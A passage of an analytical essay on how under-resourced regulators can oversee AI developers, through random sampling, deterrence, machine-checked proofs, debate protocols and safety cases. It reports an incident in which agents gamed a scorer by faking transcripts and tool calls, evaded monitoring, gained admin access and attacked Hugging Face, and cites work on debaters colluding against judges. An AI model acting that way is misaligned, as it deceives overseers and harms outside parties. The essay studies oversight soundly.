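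The more compute-intensive reviewers still don't check everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, from probes that use little compute to automated investigations. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, most activity goes through the probes first, and OpenAI sends on whatever they flag, plus a random 5 percent of the rest in case they missed something. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer. If the probes always missed some kind of misbehaviour, it would have to occur 59 times before the random sample had a 95 percent chance of including a case.

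### Reading a random sample

An agency can learn a lot from a tiny share of the records if it picks them at random. Suppose a fraction p of them are bad, meaning that they show whatever the agency is looking for. The chance that n random records are all good is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad record, this must fall to 5 percent, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

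The total number of records does not appear in the formula. If one record in a thousand is bad, the agency needs to check 2,995 records whether the developer has 100,000 or 100 million. The agency therefore doesn't have to check more records as the developer grows, provided that the share of bad records stays the same.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood spent about $400,000 analyzing 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. That paid for twelve searches through the whole set and a good deal of further analysis, so a single search cost at most about $25 per transcript. Ordinary transcripts would cost less because these were unusually long.

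| Share of records that are bad | Records needed | Cost of deep analysis ($300 each) | Cost of one search ($25 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $90,000 | $7,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $900,000 | $75,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $9 million | $750,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | $900 million | $75 million |

The American centre could afford deep analysis of the records in the first two rows on its $10 million budget. It could add the third row if it searched each record only once, but it could not afford the last row with either method.

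Researchers already screen samples large enough to be useful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an evaluation of 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts, with detailed judges for two kinds of misbehaviour, overselling success and evading monitoring. A random sample of that size would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in about 1 in 2,900 transcripts. But these transcripts came from a public dataset and the researchers' own internal traffic, so they can't be treated as a random sample of what any frontier developer's agents do.

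Reviewers might even have had warning of the Hugging Face attack if they had sampled transcripts. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the unauthorised message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Even if OpenAI had launched 90,000 agents by then, about 500 random transcripts would have had a 95 percent chance of including one of the 533. Searching them at $25 each would have cost about $12,500. The reviewers would have had to work quickly, because the board opened on the evening of 8 July and the attack began on 11 July.

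### Where sampling goes wrong

Under the 3/p rule, the required sample stays the same size only if bad records remain a stable share of the total. If their number stays the same while the total grows, p shrinks and the sample has to grow in proportion. Among three million agents, those 533 would have been about one in 5,600, and the sample would have needed almost 17,000 transcripts. If there is only one bad record, the agency has to read 95 percent of all records to have a 95 percent chance of including it. A developer's growth therefore makes one-off disasters much harder to catch by sampling, but it has almost no effect on catching habits that every copy of a model shares.

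Screening for very rare events also produces too many false alarms. Suppose an agency managed to screen three million records for something that occurs in one record in a million. It would expect three real cases. If the screen wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other records, it would also produce about 3,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, these would take the agency's staff 1,500 hours to review.

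Auditors can often do better by making the rare event more common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing, a form of stress-testing, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. If auditors can create situations where a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a million, they need 3,000 attempts instead of three million. The result shows that the model can misbehave, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

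Some harm is visible only when several records are put together. Agents on the message board shared about 6,000 files, each split into hundreds or thousands of entries. Nobody could have rebuilt a file from a random 1 percent of the entries. If the evidence is two particular records, such as a request and its reply, a 1 percent sample has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both. Sampling whole groups of records, such as everything one evaluation produced in a day, helps, but the agency then sees fewer groups for the same money.

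However, coordination can leave traces in individual records. One agent on the board, PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed work further down. METR took a random sample of 30 transcripts and found that nine of the agents had received assignments that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent, but even 15 percent would show that something was organising the agents. Working out the organisers' aims took far more reading.

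An agency must also recognise the bad records it reads. At least 96 of the 1,300 or so transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. A random sample of 40 would very probably have included one. But METR's AI classifiers missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. If reviewers recognise only a fraction r of the bad records they read, the sample has to be 3 / (p × r), so a reviewer who misses half of them needs to read twice as many records.

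A larger sample doesn't help when the record is incomplete. Most of METR's transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) had been reset. METR believes it had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity. It saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, but it couldn't rule this out because agents had obtained administrator access by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents.

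The agency also has to know that a set of records exists before it can sample it. A sample drawn only from activity that OpenAI monitored would have missed the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also chose the dates of METR's investigation and selected the transcripts. It found the first 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, which was sensible for studying the attack but a poor way to find out what agents usually did. A developer acting in bad faith could withhold bad records. If 1 percent of its records were bad and it withheld nine-tenths of those, the agency would need to sample roughly 3,000 records instead of 299, and if it withheld all of them, no sample would find any.

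### Deterrence without parity

An agency doesn't have to catch every breach if the prospect of being caught discourages most of them. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who weigh what they stand to gain against what they expect to lose. If a breach is worth G to a developer, the chance of being caught is q and the penalty is F, the breach does not pay when

q × F > G

The developer's compute appears nowhere in this condition. It matters only if it makes breaches harder to find or more profitable.

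A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion over its general-purpose models, because the EU AI Act limits such fines to 3 percent of turnover. A breach that saves the developer €75 million would lose money on average once the chance of being caught and fined the maximum exceeds 5 percent. If the breach leaves traces in one record in a thousand, an overseer needs to check 52 random records to have a 5 percent chance of finding one with traces. Deep analysis of all 52 would cost about $16,000.

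That is the most favourable case. One suspicious record may not prove a breach, and the Commission may impose less than the maximum fine. If the developer expected a fine of €150 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent, and the agency would need to read about 700 records. That is still much less work than reading all of them.

A developer can also save more by committing a breach than it would lose to the maximum fine. The developer with a $40 billion compute bill would save $4 billion a year by not monitoring its inference. If the Commission treated this as a breach, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would exceed the saving only if turnover were above $133 billion. Below that, a developer that weighed only the fine against the saving would skip the monitoring even if it were certain to be caught. Real developers have other reasons to monitor, and OpenAI expanded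 its monitoring system days before the AI Office sent its first requests for information. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market may also deter a large developer more than any fine.

Becker's condition takes the chance of being caught as given. In an inspection game, a type of model that game theorists developed during the Cold War to study arms control, the inspector chooses too. If the agency always inspected, the developer would comply and the inspections would be wasted. If the agency never inspected, the developer would break the rules. In the simplest version, where an inspection always finds a breach, each side ends up choosing at random, with

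chance of inspection = G / F

chance of breach = c / b

where c is the cost of an inspection and b is what catching a breach is worth to the agency.

In this game, a larger fine leads to fewer inspections and leaves the rate of breaches unchanged. Cheaper inspections do reduce breaches. If an inspection costs €1 million and catching a breach is worth €50 million, the developer breaks the rules 2 percent of the time. If AI agents cut the cost to €100,000, the figure falls to 0.2 percent. This benefit doesn't depend on how many agents the developer has, as long as the developer doesn't use them to make inspections harder. The agency can do even better by publicly binding itself to inspect slightly more often than G / F, because the expected fine then exceeds the gain from a breach.

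Evidence from a sample is noisy, so a careless rule can punish developers that comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies how to deter developers that break a rule without driving out those that follow it. In its scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that sets the price it may charge according to the evidence about its model. In an invented example, the fee is €10 million and the licence earns €12 million if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A compliant developer that passes 95 percent of the time expects to earn €11.4 million, so it enters. A non-compliant developer that passes half the time expects €6 million and stays out, so the regulator never has to prove that it broke the rules.

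Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two kinds of developer only if a technical condition holds and every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Many plausible rules don't meet the second condition. Suppose a model must answer at least 80 percent of questions correctly in both English and French. One model scores 95 percent in English and 70 in French, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each question to one of them at random scores 82.5 percent in both languages and passes. The regulator could treat all such mixtures as violations, but it would then also exclude some developers that comply. Safety rules are often checklists of several separate requirements, which usually have the same problem.

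The threat of inspection can also lead to concealment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, and they expected it to reject those answers. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to fool it, for example by faking their transcripts. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. A developer with plenty of spare compute could similarly decide that hiding a breach was easier than ending it.

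Deterrence is poor protection against irreversible harm. A breach rate of 2 percent may be acceptable for late paperwork, but not for releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic. In Becker's model, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of being caught. If the harm is €100 billion and the chance is 5 percent, the fine would be €2 trillion, more than any developer could pay and over 1,000 times the maximum fine in the example. The agency therefore has to prevent such a breach or stop it in time, so it needs to cover nearly everything that could cause one.

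A penalty also can't deter a mistake that the developer doesn't know it is making. OpenAI did not decide to let its agents attack Hugging Face, and it gained nothing from the attack. Fines for accidents could push developers to look harder for their own errors, but a developer that expects to be punished mainly for what it finds may prefer not to look, or not to let anyone else look. METR stands by its conclusions about the attack, but acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions in drafting and redacting its report.

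## When checking is cheaper than producing

An agency that has to prevent a disaster can't rely on samples and fines, but it may not need to do all the analysis itself. It could require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, and then check what the developer submits. Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

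The argument that a small checker can keep up with a large producer has three premises:

1. The developer has to produce the evidence.
2. The developer can put the evidence in a form that is cheap to check.
3. If the evidence fails a check, or the agency can't check it, the agency rejects the claim.

A developer that has to produce the evidence also spends compute on every search that leads nowhere, while the agency spends it only on checking the result. Without the rule about failed checks, a developer with plenty of compute could submit ten thousand pages that nobody can follow and win because nobody found the mistake.

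How cheap the checks must be depends on the compute ratio. Suppose that checking a claim takes a fraction v of the compute that went into producing it. If the developer spends all its analytic compute on producing claims, the agency can check every one of them when

v ≤ 1 / compute ratio

If a developer has 300 times the agency's compute, the agency can check everything the developer produces only if checking takes at most 0.33 percent of the compute that producing takes. If that percentage stays the same, a developer that grows faster than the agency will eventually produce more than the agency can check. But if the compute needed for checking hardly rises with the compute used for producing, the percentage falls as the developer grows, and the agency can keep up.

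### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical proof comes closest to meeting all three conditions. A proof in Lean consists of steps so small that a computer program can test each one against fixed rules. The time this takes depends on the proof, not on how hard the proof was to find. Rewriting an ordinary proof in Lean can take a lot of work, but the producer can do it, so the checker only has to run the program.

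In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Two Lean proofs of similar length would take about the same amount of computing to check, even if one had taken that much more to find.

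About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the rest, checking may well take longer than producing. If each family has one main result, around 216 had no Lean proof. At three hours each, producing them would have taken the model 27 days of continuous computing. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. At one month each, reviewing all 216 would take a single expert 18 years.

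A day after releasing 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians don't accept a claim until somebody has proved it, so a failed check counts against whoever made the claim. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on such releases want companies to supply proofs in Lean or a similar system wherever possible.

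Some work remains for people even when the proof is complete. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for ten results OpenAI published in August contained no "sorry", the word that marks a skipped step. A reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one the company claims to have proved. Software specifications need the same check. A developer could prove in Lean that its agents never connect to the internet without approval, but the proof would be worthless if the specification let agents approve each other's requests.

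### Debate before a weaker judge

Most claims about AI models, such as the claim that an answer is harmful, can't be proved in Lean because they depend on human judgement. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to check such claims. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. Each side attacks a particular step in the other's argument until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

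*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large piece of code, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second objects to a step that calls a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

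The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In practice, the honest side might need far more than it has to refute a lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption for a large class of questions. Take a question that a computation of T steps can answer, where some of the steps ask for a human judgement. Up to constant factors, their theorem allows each participant the following:

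| Participant | Computing allowed |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | T × log T steps |
| Dishonest debater | Unlimited |
| Judge | l × log T steps, where l is the length of one question to a human, and a fixed number of human judgements |

Under the theorem, the honest debater always wins if people give consistent judgements and the participants can question separate copies of each debater. Questioning separate copies makes it harder to keep up a lie.

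In an invented example, the developer's model claims to have added up 1,024 numbers and writes down the running total after each one. The agency's model redoes the additions and objects to line 613, where the developer's model wrote 28,210 + 37 = 28,257. The judge does that one addition, gets 28,247 and rejects the claim. Even if the developer's model had used a million times as much compute to choose its false total, at least one line would still have been wrong.

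*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to decide a debate about a computation with s elementary logical operations. That is 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

However, the agency's model had to redo all 1,024 additions. Under the theorem, judging takes little computing, but somebody still has to pay for an honest opponent, which does about as much work as it takes to establish the claim honestly. If a claim takes $10,000 of computing to establish, the opponent needs about $10,000 too, whether the developer can spend a million dollars defending it or a billion. If the claim takes $100 million, a small agency can't afford the opponent. Debate therefore removes the advantage of having more compute than a claim needs, but the agency still needs enough to establish the claim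 itself.

The 2023 paper also includes a version of debate for cases where people's judgements differ. Suppose a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would consider it flawed. If its opponent challenges that prediction, the judge polls people, and the model wins if the share who consider the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters. The honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time in this version, and repeating the debate can raise that rate as close to 100 percent as desired.

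The number of judgements is fixed, but even where errors in judgement don't grow on their way to the final answer, the protocol as printed would require about 20 million of them on the disputed step. Its designers chose the constants for the proof, and their Lean version uses different ones, so a practical system might need far fewer judgements. Both versions also require an argument written out so fully that people could, with enough time, check every step.

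### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of compute, so other forms of debate let a debater split a claim into parts and develop only the part under challenge. This creates the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano named in 2020. Suppose a number with 600 digits is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim into ten parts, saying that there are no factors in the first tenth of the range, none in the second, and so on. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but can't tell which.

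In an obfuscated argument, even the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is. A developer could therefore submit a long safety argument with an error that neither its own agents nor the agency's can find. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a developer might produce one without planning to.

Prover-estimator debate removes the need for the honest side to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and it earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error.

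If one part in four is false and neither model knows which, the estimator can give each part a 25 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a part that is true, so the estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If the prover splits that part into four in the same way, the error shrinks to about 6 points, and after five rounds it is about 0.1 points. A prover that can't show where the estimates are wrong gets almost no reward, so the hidden flaw now counts against the side that made the argument.

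The estimator needs more compute than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows exponentially with the number of parts. Going from two parts to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million, so each split must produce only a few parts. The method also rejects some sound arguments, because it can't distinguish a correct argument that depends on every detail from a false one of the same kind. Specialists can also miss flaws in such work. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its co-authors found and fixed.

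Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and the developer's model lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. An opponent that checks ten of the 66 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding one. But if the model lists only 50, a single misreported study could overturn the claim, and checking ten would find that study only a fifth of the time. Under the new rules, the developer's model loses if the opponent points out that one error could overturn its argument.

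Checking can save a lot of work when arguments rest on further arguments. If each study's verdict depended on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there would be 970,299 items at the bottom. An opponent that followed about 190 random paths down the three levels would have a 95 percent chance of reaching a false item, if every level were as robust as the 66 out of 99. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement purely as a source of answers. An agency that must decide about one dangerous model needs a guarantee like theirs, which covers each individual claim, whereas prover-estimator debate catches false claims only on average.

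### Weaker overseers in practice

The theorems assume a judge who settles small disputes correctly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well real models oversee stronger ones in four games. It measured strength in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap in general ability, it estimated that oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in debate, barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. Oversight would succeed only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other games, which involved spotting a liar, finding malicious code and stopping a simulated escape. Success rates fell further when the stronger side improved.

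The other games don't test the argument that checking takes less work than producing, because the stronger model doesn't have to prove anything. In the code game, for example, it hides a flaw and the overseer has to find it. The low success rates are a warning of what happens when an agency has to use a weaker model to search for problems and the developer doesn't have to supply evidence. However, the models are now old, and they were only role-playing deception because the researchers told them to.

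Newer results on debate are mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an agency needs a critic that is better than its judge at recognising wrong answers. One critique gave most of the benefit, so the agency may not need a long debate.

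In a study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between two AI systems helped human judges more consistently than AI judges. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent on questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, didn't help. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain their low initial accuracy. About two in five were still wrong after the debate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

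The weakest judges may do better when two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), these judges gained about 6 percent with this method, while stronger judges did slightly worse. An agency that used it would have to trust the advisers not to agree on a falsehood. Engels and colleagues point out a similar weakness in debate, where advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

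### Safety cases

A developer can present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on narrower claims, each supported by evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for AI in which training through debate helps make a model honest. Elasky and colleagues note that this case depends on several further assumptions, including some about obfuscated arguments.

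Suppose a developer argues that its new model won't carry out a serious cyberattack. The table shows some claims its safety case might contain.

| Claim | How the agency could check it | Cost compared with producing it |
|---|---|---|
| If three safeguards each fail once in 200 attempts, independently of each other, all three fail together once in 8 million | Redo the calculation | Almost nothing |
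| The program that controls internet access meets its specification | Run the Lean proof and read the specification | Very low |
| The model succeeded in 2 percent of 5,000 test attacks | Rerun 200 attacks chosen at random | 4 percent |
| The safeguards really do fail independently | Search for attacks that defeat several at once | Possibly higher |
| The model would not do much better with more tokens | Run the tests with larger budgets | Often higher |
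| The safety case covers every serious danger | Search for others | No clear limit |

Rerunning a few tests is enough to expose a badly wrong result. If the true success rate were 10 percent instead of 2, the 200 reruns would produce about 20 successes instead of four. The agency should choose the tests after the developer has submitted its results, so that the developer can't take special care over those 200. The reruns use 4 percent as much compute as the developer's tests, which is too much for the agency to check every result this way at a compute ratio of 300. But 200 reruns would also be enough to check 100,000 test attacks, and the share would then be only 0.2 percent.

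Rerunning a test can't show that the developer chose the right one. If the token budget was too small, the agency will get the same misleading result. And if the safeguards share a weakness, the figure of one in 8 million is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct, because it assumes that they fail independently. An agency could accept both the calculation and the test results and still approve a dangerous model.

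Omissions are even harder to check, because every supporting claim in a safety case can be true while the main claim is false. Before the Hugging Face attack, a safety case that covered only OpenAI's internal use of coding agents could have been entirely accurate and still left out the unmonitored evaluations where the attack began. Debate doesn't solve this problem, because its theorems assume that people can easily tell whether the parts of an argument, if true, are enough to establish the whole.

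Once somebody has named a danger, it is easy to check whether a safety case deals with it. Finding the danger may take as much work as any research the developer does. The agency needs only one person or agent to find it, but nobody can prove that there is nothing left to find. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate therefore doesn't cover the question of whether any dangers remain, because it applies only to questions where both "yes" and "no" have a proof of limited length.

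The argument for a small checker therefore holds for calculations, formal proofs, reported test results and specific dangers already found. It also holds for longer arguments that can survive a few errors, if the agency can provide a capable opponent. It fails for claims that nothing has been overlooked. No developer can prove that it has thought of everything, so an agency that rejected every claim it couldn't check would have to reject all safety cases. The agency has to take that claim partly on trust or search for overlooked dangers itself, and the developer has the advantage in that search because it has more compute and earlier access to the model.

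## When the developer's analysis is aimed at the agency

A developer with more capacity for analysis than the agency can use that capacity to find dangers and report them, so that the agency learns more than it could have alone. The developer can also use its AI agents to win a dispute with the agency over what a rule requires, what a test result means or how large a fine should be. A single safety report may both inform the agency and defend the developer.

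### Analysis the agency can use

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, offers the hopeful prediction that AI agents will make much of compliance cheap by testing models, watching for incidents, filing transparency reports and even corresponding with regulators. People often oppose new rules because compliance is expensive. If it became cheaper, legislators could demand more safety for the same money. For example, if the price of an evaluation fell from $100,000 to $10,000, they could require ten a year for what one used to cost the developer.

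The savings come only once the tools exist, so the paper proposes "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work. In its sample law, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models without permission would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a suitable tool is available. The tool would have to determine whether the law covers a model, err no more than 1 percent of the time in either direction and cost at most $10,000 per model, though these figures are placeholders. The paper concedes that such a law could take effect too late if the danger arrives before the tool. Automation also wouldn't reduce some compliance burdens, such as a compulsory six-month wait.

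A developer's analysis raises the agency's absolute capacity if the agency needs the work, receives it and can check it with less effort than doing it again. If the developer hands over X units of useful analysis, and v is again the cost of checking as a fraction of the cost of producing, then

agency's capacity with help = A + (1 − v) × X

as long as the agency has enough capacity to check everything. An agency with 200 units of its own that receives 1,000 units and can check them for 4 percent of the effort, as in the earlier example of rerunning test attacks, ends up with 1,160. If checking takes more effort than producing, as it can with a long argument that hides its flaws, v is above 1 and the agency would do better to ignore the material and do its own analysis.

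The developer's compute appears in this formula only through X, and a developer may do a great deal of analysis but disclose little of it. The developer's honesty matters too, because the agency can check a trustworthy source less thoroughly. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes an automated "Inspector" that judges whether an AI system complies with the law and a "Mechanic" that repairs any faults until the Inspector finds none. A regulator could run its own Inspector, but the Inspector needs complete, current information and a way to verify information from untrusted sources. Marino and Lane note that verifying such information without direct access to the system is still an unsolved problem.

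Extra compute can even make an automated check less reliable. A tool that meets the sample law's standard could wrongly clear 1 percent of the models the law covers. A developer could privately run it on 300 slightly different versions of a covered model for $3 million. If the tool's errors were independent, it would have a 95 percent chance of clearing at least one version. The developer could then submit only that version, and the agency would see a clean result. If the agency saw all 300 results, it would know that the developer had picked out a version that passed.

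The law can punish this kind of conduct, but only if someone discovers it. *Automated Compliance* suggests that firms using an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, but firms that mislead or manipulate the tool should lose that protection. The European Commission may reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### Two models of a dispute

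Economists use contest success functions to calculate each side's chance of winning from the effort it puts in. In the version introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock, an agency that puts in effort A against a developer's D wins with probability

A^m / (A^m + D^m) = 1 / (1 + R^m)

where R is the ratio D / A and m is how strongly effort counts. Effort counts in full when m is 1 and has diminishing returns when m is lower. The table gives the agency's chance for three ratios: the earlier estimate of 5.6 for staff, the estimate of 300 for analytic compute, and 1,000.

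| Developer's effort divided by the agency's | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 15% | 30% | 41% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 5.5% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 20% |

At a ratio of 1,000, the agency has almost no chance if m is 1, but wins one dispute in five if m is 0.2. When the ratio refers to compute, m reflects diminishing returns both from compute to analysis and from analysis to persuading a judge. If analysis grows with the square root of compute, and the odds of winning grow with the square root of analysis, m is 0.25 and the agency's chance is 15 percent. Any value of m for a real regulatory dispute is a guess, but it seems likely to be well below 1.

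Hirshleifer proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two efforts. The agency's chance is

1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A)))

where k sets how much each unit of difference matters. As noted earlier, equal growth on both sides favours the larger one under this formula but not under Tullock's. The next table shows by how much, with k at 0.01.

| Agency's effort | Developer's effort | Ratio formula, m = 1 | Ratio formula, m = 0.2 | Difference formula |
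|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 39% | 29% |
| 20 | 200 | 9% | 39% | 14% |
| 50 | 500 | 9% | 39% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 39% | 0.01% |

Under the difference formula, the agency ends up with almost no chance, even though it can do ten times as much as before.

The right formula depends on the dispute. The ratio formula has broad theoretical support, since Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that all four of the ways they identify to derive contest functions can produce the family it belongs to. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula more suitable where information is imperfect and the stronger side gets tired or distracted, so the weaker side has some chance of winning even if it does nothing. Many regulatory disputes seem to fit that description, since a judge may notice a breach that the agency argued badly.

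The choice matters less if analysis has steeply diminishing returns. If each side's effective effort is the natural logarithm of its compute, Hirshleifer's formula becomes

1 / (1 + e^(k(ln D − ln A))) = 1 / (1 + (D / A)^k)

which is Tullock's formula with m equal to k. Equal growth in compute then leaves the agency's chances unchanged in both models. It hurts the agency under the difference formula only if useful analysis grows faster than the logarithm of compute, as it does when agents read more documents or raise more objections.

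A developer also has little reason to use its whole capacity in one dispute. If losing would cost it V, and m is 1, its best total spending under the ratio formula is √(V × A) − A, and the agency's chance of winning is then √(A / V). Against an agency that spends €1 million on a case, a developer facing a €1.5 billion fine should spend about €38 million, and the agency's chance is 2.6 percent. If the agency spends €10 million, the developer should spend about €112 million, and the agency's chance rises to 8 percent. The amount at stake therefore limits the spending ratio in a single dispute, although a large developer would still greatly outspend the agency.

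Some agencies may decide not to fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values winning four times as much as the other and puts in 66 units of effort. The other side puts in none and settles for a 7 percent chance of winning. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, by Ewerhart and Sun, finds that when luck plays a moderate or large part in such contests, at most one side makes any effort. An agency that expects to lose expensive cases may stop bringing them. Outsiders would then see few disputes and might wrongly conclude that developers were obeying the rules.

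### What carries over from attack and defence

In these formulas, a unit of effort is equally useful for attacking a position and defending it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why growth on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later, the pattern mentioned earlier for cybersecurity. In its model of cyberattacks, a program has a fixed number of flaws. The attacker and the defender each search at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found and repaired.

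The same model can describe an agency preparing a decision against a developer. Let the draft have N weak points, and let one unit of effort find one of them. The agency corrects those it finds, and the developer attacks the rest:

points the developer can attack = min(N, D) × (N − min(N, A)) / N

Suppose the draft has 100 weak points and the developer always has ten times the agency's capacity. When the agency has one unit of effort, the developer can attack about ten points. That number rises to 90 when the agency has ten units, then falls to 50 when it has 50 and to zero when it has 100. At first the developer finds more and more points that the agency missed, but once the agency can find them all, the developer's extra capacity is useless.

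Garfinkel and Dafoe derive this pattern from four conditions. A fully defended point must withstand attack, the defender must eventually be able to defend every point, the attacker must find gaps before then, and the whole attack must fail if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to surround a ship would get in one another's way. As both sides add missiles, the attacker's advantage keeps growing.

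A short decision based on a few documented facts could meet all four conditions. An agency that accuses a developer of failing to report an incident must show that the incident happened, that the developer knew and that no report arrived. It can have AI agents look for flaws in its case on each point before publishing the decision. Using the same AI model as the developer may even help, since Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws.

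But arguments differ from software in ways that hurt the agency. Repairing a software flaw removes it, but a judge may still reject a well-supported claim about whether a safeguard was "adequate". The developer can also raise new issues, such as new test results, so the number of points the agency must defend may grow with the developer's capacity. And as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, the later advantage for defenders depends on their investing. An agency whose budget stays level while developers expand will never reach the stage at which growth helps it.

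The roles reverse when the agency looks for flaws in a developer's safety case, because the developer is then the defender. Its greater capacity lets it find the flaws before the agency does. If it repairs them, the model becomes safer, and the agency loses nothing by finding little to criticise. But if it only rewrites the safety case to make them harder to see, the agency may approve a dangerous model.

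### Whether AI arguments move people

The contest models assume that effort wins disputes. The best evidence that AI can sway the people who decide them is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people in an online panel chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or with an AI about something unrelated. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

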